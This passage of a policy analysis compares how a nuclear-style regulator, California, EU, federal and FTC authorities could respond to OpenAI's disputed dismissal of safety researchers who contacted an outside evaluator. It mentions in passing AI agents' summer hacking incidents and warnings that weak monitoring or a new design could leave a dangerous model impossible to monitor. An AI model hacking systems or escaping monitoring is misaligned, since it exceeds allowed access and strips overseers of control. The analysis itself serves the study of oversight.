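None of the three appears to have filed a public complaint or lawsuit. Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The lawmakers could not issue subpoenas because they were in the minority party. OpenAI had only partly answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar, and in September his office complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to Constantin, the lawmakers also wrote that OpenAI's August reply left out the warnings two employees had given executives about weak monitoring of model tests.

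California has gone further, though its case concerns the hacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating OpenAI when the dismissals became public, and had just served a subpoena about its AI incidents (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On November 16 he sued the company, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigations. CyberScoop's report on the suit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), does not mention the dismissals.

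### A nuclear-style regulator's first month

If an AI regulator with the NRC's powers had learned of the dismissals on October 1, it would have needed two separate inquiries. An inquiry into whether OpenAI had retaliated could have taken years, as at Wolf Creek, but the regulator could have started immediately on finding out whether the remaining staff were afraid to speak.

In the first week, the regulator could demand written answers under oath, as the NRC did from the University of Missouri. It could ask what rules governed contact with METR in September, who had approved the researchers' contacts, and what managers had told staff about the dismissals. It could also read the confidential material that OpenAI will not describe in public. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company would benefit too, because a credible outsider could confirm it without revealing any secrets.

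During the next two weeks, inspectors could interview safety staff in private. If eight of 40 interviewees said they would hesitate to take a concern to their manager, that would reach the 20% mark that the NRC has historically treated as a possible problem. The inspectors would also need to ask when the hesitation began, since it might have existed before October.

By the end of the month, the regulator could send OpenAI a chilling-effect letter or decide that it did not need one. The regulator would be wise to finish the interviews first, because if most of the staff thought the dismissals were justified, a public letter might worry them for no reason.

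The regulator's most useful request would be for OpenAI to put in writing what staff may tell METR or another outside evaluator from now on, who has to approve it, and where staff can go if a manager refuses. The researchers' letter describes policies on the hack and its investigation as "being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the regulator could make this request without deciding who was right about September. OpenAI would have little reason to object, because it said in an internal memo reported by TechCrunch that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including support for open dialogue with outside safety experts.

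None of this would give the researchers their jobs back, and OpenAI would normally have another 30 days to answer the letter. But its staff would know what they were allowed to say, which matters most while outside evaluators are still working. In fact, no authority appears to have asked OpenAI's employees in October whether they were still willing to speak.

### Does the law protect talking to METR?

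Soon after the news broke, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that California law protects people who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock did not judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

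The laws and policies covered so far give him little reason to change that view.

| Law or policy | Would it protect a report to METR? |
|---|---|
| **SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law** | No. METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague with power to investigate |
| **Federal contractor statutes** | No. METR is not on the list of recipients |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley** | Only for a report of fraud, and only if METR counted as "working for the employer" |
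| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill)** | Probably not, unless METR counted as part of the company |
| **EU Whistleblower Directive** | Only if OpenAI had made METR one of its internal reporting channels, or the conditions for going public applied |
| **NRC rule, if it covered AI** | Probably not. It protects reports to the employer or the regulator |
| **OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy** | Only for contact that OpenAI had authorized |

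An employee could argue that METR was acting for OpenAI, which had brought it in, so telling METR amounted to telling the company. But METR's audit was supposed to be independent, which weakens this argument. The more independent an evaluator is, the harder it is to treat a conversation with it as an internal report.

Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendments would not close this gap, because the amendments protect evaluators but do not clearly protect an employee who speaks to one.

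The researchers may have a better claim based on what they told OpenAI itself. According to their letter, Balesni coordinated with board members and executives. If he warned one of them that a new design would make a dangerous model impossible to monitor, that would be an internal report, and his claim wouldn't depend on whether the law protected his contacts outside the company. He would still have to show that the warning met the law's test for danger or wrongdoing and contributed to his dismissal. The letter of October 8 can't serve as that warning, because the three wrote it after OpenAI had dismissed them.

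There is a good argument for Bullock's view that the law should not protect these disclosures. A private group may have weak security, and an employee could describe almost any leak as a consultation about safety. But the argument is much weaker when the disclosure is to an evaluator the company appointed. A narrow law could protect good-faith reports to such an evaluator about the matters it was appointed to examine, without protecting the sharing of unrelated secrets.

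The Millstone order offers a precedent by which workers could take concerns to the independent consultants, who had to pass them to the NRC if the worker would not. A similar arrangement will soon matter beyond OpenAI, because the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already finalizing contracts with outside assessors in October. If employees aren't sure what they may tell an auditor, the auditor will mostly learn what managers choose to disclose.

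### What California could do

Any of the three could complain to the Labor Commissioner or sue OpenAI under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees, because they helped investigate the hack. Whether Wang was covered would depend on her duties as a program manager.

A lawsuit could be the fastest current option, because a judge could temporarily reinstate a researcher within weeks. But the researcher would first need evidence of a protected report, and contact with METR probably would not be enough.

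Bonta could act without a complaint from a worker. Korbak's and Balesni's messages about the hack could be relevant to his existing suit, so he could plausibly ask for them and for OpenAI's records of why it dismissed the two researchers. According to CyberScoop, Bonta blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" in the suit. The evidence would support that claim if it showed that managers had punished dissent, but would weaken it if it showed that the researchers had broken clear rules. A win or settlement could lead to changes in how OpenAI handles concerns, but that could take years.

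Bonta's investigation also shows how much harder it is to get information from a company that holds no license. He sued about seven weeks after announcing the September subpoena, alleging that OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. By contrast, when Union Electric refused an investigation at Callaway, a licensing board suspended its construction permits until it relented.

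### What the European Commission could do

The AI Office could send OpenAI an information request without waiting for a complaint. Its October requests to the company already covered external evaluation, so a question about what staff may tell evaluators would fit. OpenAI would risk a large fine for a misleading answer, but not for the dismissals themselves.

The researchers, or a colleague still at OpenAI, could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. They would need to report a possible breach of the AI Act, such as inadequate monitoring of a model. The office would acknowledge the report within days but could not reinstate anyone. The Directive probably doesn't protect staff in California.

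### What federal agencies could do

OpenAI sells to the federal government, so the contractor statutes may apply. A researcher who had told a responsible manager or a federal official about a substantial and specific danger could complain to the inspector general of the agency concerned. Even if the researcher had filed on October 1, the normal time limits would give the agency until the end of April 2027 to rule. It could then order OpenAI to reinstate the researcher and pay damages. As a customer, an agency could also ask OpenAI about the dismissals, but the government's new AI clause does not appear to entitle it to an answer.

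The Labor Department can do the least. It would need a complaint to act, and the laws it enforces do not cover most warnings about dangerous models. The three researchers have until about the end of March 2027 to file under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they would need to have reported fraud, and none has publicly described doing so. The 30-day limit for a complaint about workplace safety has passed.

The FTC already has an open investigation of OpenAI and can demand documents and testimony. It would need to connect the dismissals to a misleading claim. One candidate is OpenAI's October 9 statement, quoted by AFP, that it has never fired employees for raising concerns and does not do so. If internal records contradicted that statement, the FTC could call it false, but it would still have to show that the statement was likely to affect whether people choose OpenAI's products. If it succeeded, it could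 seek an order requiring outside review of future dismissals.

### How the authorities compare

The table shows what each authority could do about these dismissals under each of the five enforcement tasks. The first row is hypothetical. A dash means the authority has no effective power to do that task in this case.

| Authority | Setting a duty | Detecting trouble | Sanctioning a breach | Ordering changes | Checking that they last |
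|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear-style regulator** | Ban on retaliation, plus wider duties by order | Staff interviews and answers under oath | Fine, if it proves retaliation | Order backed by the license | Repeated inspections |
| **California Labor Commissioner and courts** | SB 53's ban on retaliation | A researcher's complaint or lawsuit | Up to $10,000, plus damages | Reinstatement; perhaps wider court orders | — |
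| **California attorney general** | The same ban, through general business law | Subpoenas and evidence from the current suit | Possibly a small penalty under general business law | Court order or settlement | A monitor, if the order or settlement provides one |
| **EU AI Office** | Only the voluntary code | Information requests and whistleblower reports | — | Only if OpenAI offers commitments | Further information requests |
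| **Federal buyers** | Contractor statutes | Inspector general, after a complaint | — | Reinstatement; wider changes through a debarment agreement | A monitor, if the agreement provides one |
| **Labor Department** | — | — | — | — | — |
| **FTC** | OpenAI's own public claims | Documents and testimony | — | Consent order, if a claim misled consumers | Outside assessments, usually under a 20-year order |

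The Labor Commissioner and courts have no regular way to check on OpenAI after a worker's case ends. A court can enforce its order, but normally only if someone reports a breach. A researcher who had settled and moved to another company would have little reason to watch how OpenAI treated the people who stayed.

The EU AI Office cannot fine a company for retaliation, because the Directive leaves those penalties to national authorities. Federal buyers cannot impose fines either, because the contractor statutes provide only remedies for the worker, and debarment is not supposed to be a punishment.

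All five of the Labor Department's cells are empty because OpenAI had no duty that the department could enforce unless the researchers reported something covered by one of the department's laws. Without such a report, the department would have no basis for a full investigation and no breach to sanction or correct. If one of the researchers had reported fraud, the department could investigate and order reinstatement, but it still couldn't fine OpenAI or monitor the rest of the workplace.

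The FTC's empty cell reflects its usual inability to fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

Several authorities could obtain some of the facts, and a few might eventually change OpenAI's workplace. They differ most from a nuclear-style regulator in what they could do during the first month. Unless an authority first finds a legal claim that fits the dismissals, it has no routine way to interview the remaining staff and make the company respond to what they say.

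### The January dismissal

OpenAI and the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026 also disagree about the reason for her dismissal, but her case raises a different legal problem. She had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station.

If she raised her objection with managers, she told the right people. But harm to children from sexual content doesn't easily fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a breach of another law. The October researchers worked on risks much closer to those SB 53 was written for, but some of their disputed communications went to people outside the company whom the law does not list.

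Two disputed dismissals in a year do not establish a pattern. OpenAI might have had good reasons for both, one or neither. Even a finding that OpenAI retaliated in October would not show how often it retaliates, or whether other developers treat their staff better.

The October case also tests the current laws where they are especially weak. An engineer who took evidence of a skipped safety test directly to California's attorney general would have a much stronger claim than the three researchers. The researchers were also unusually visible, with a public letter and 20 members of Congress asking questions on their behalf. A contract tester who is never given another assignment may attract no attention at all, and we can learn little from the October case about whether any authority would hear of it.
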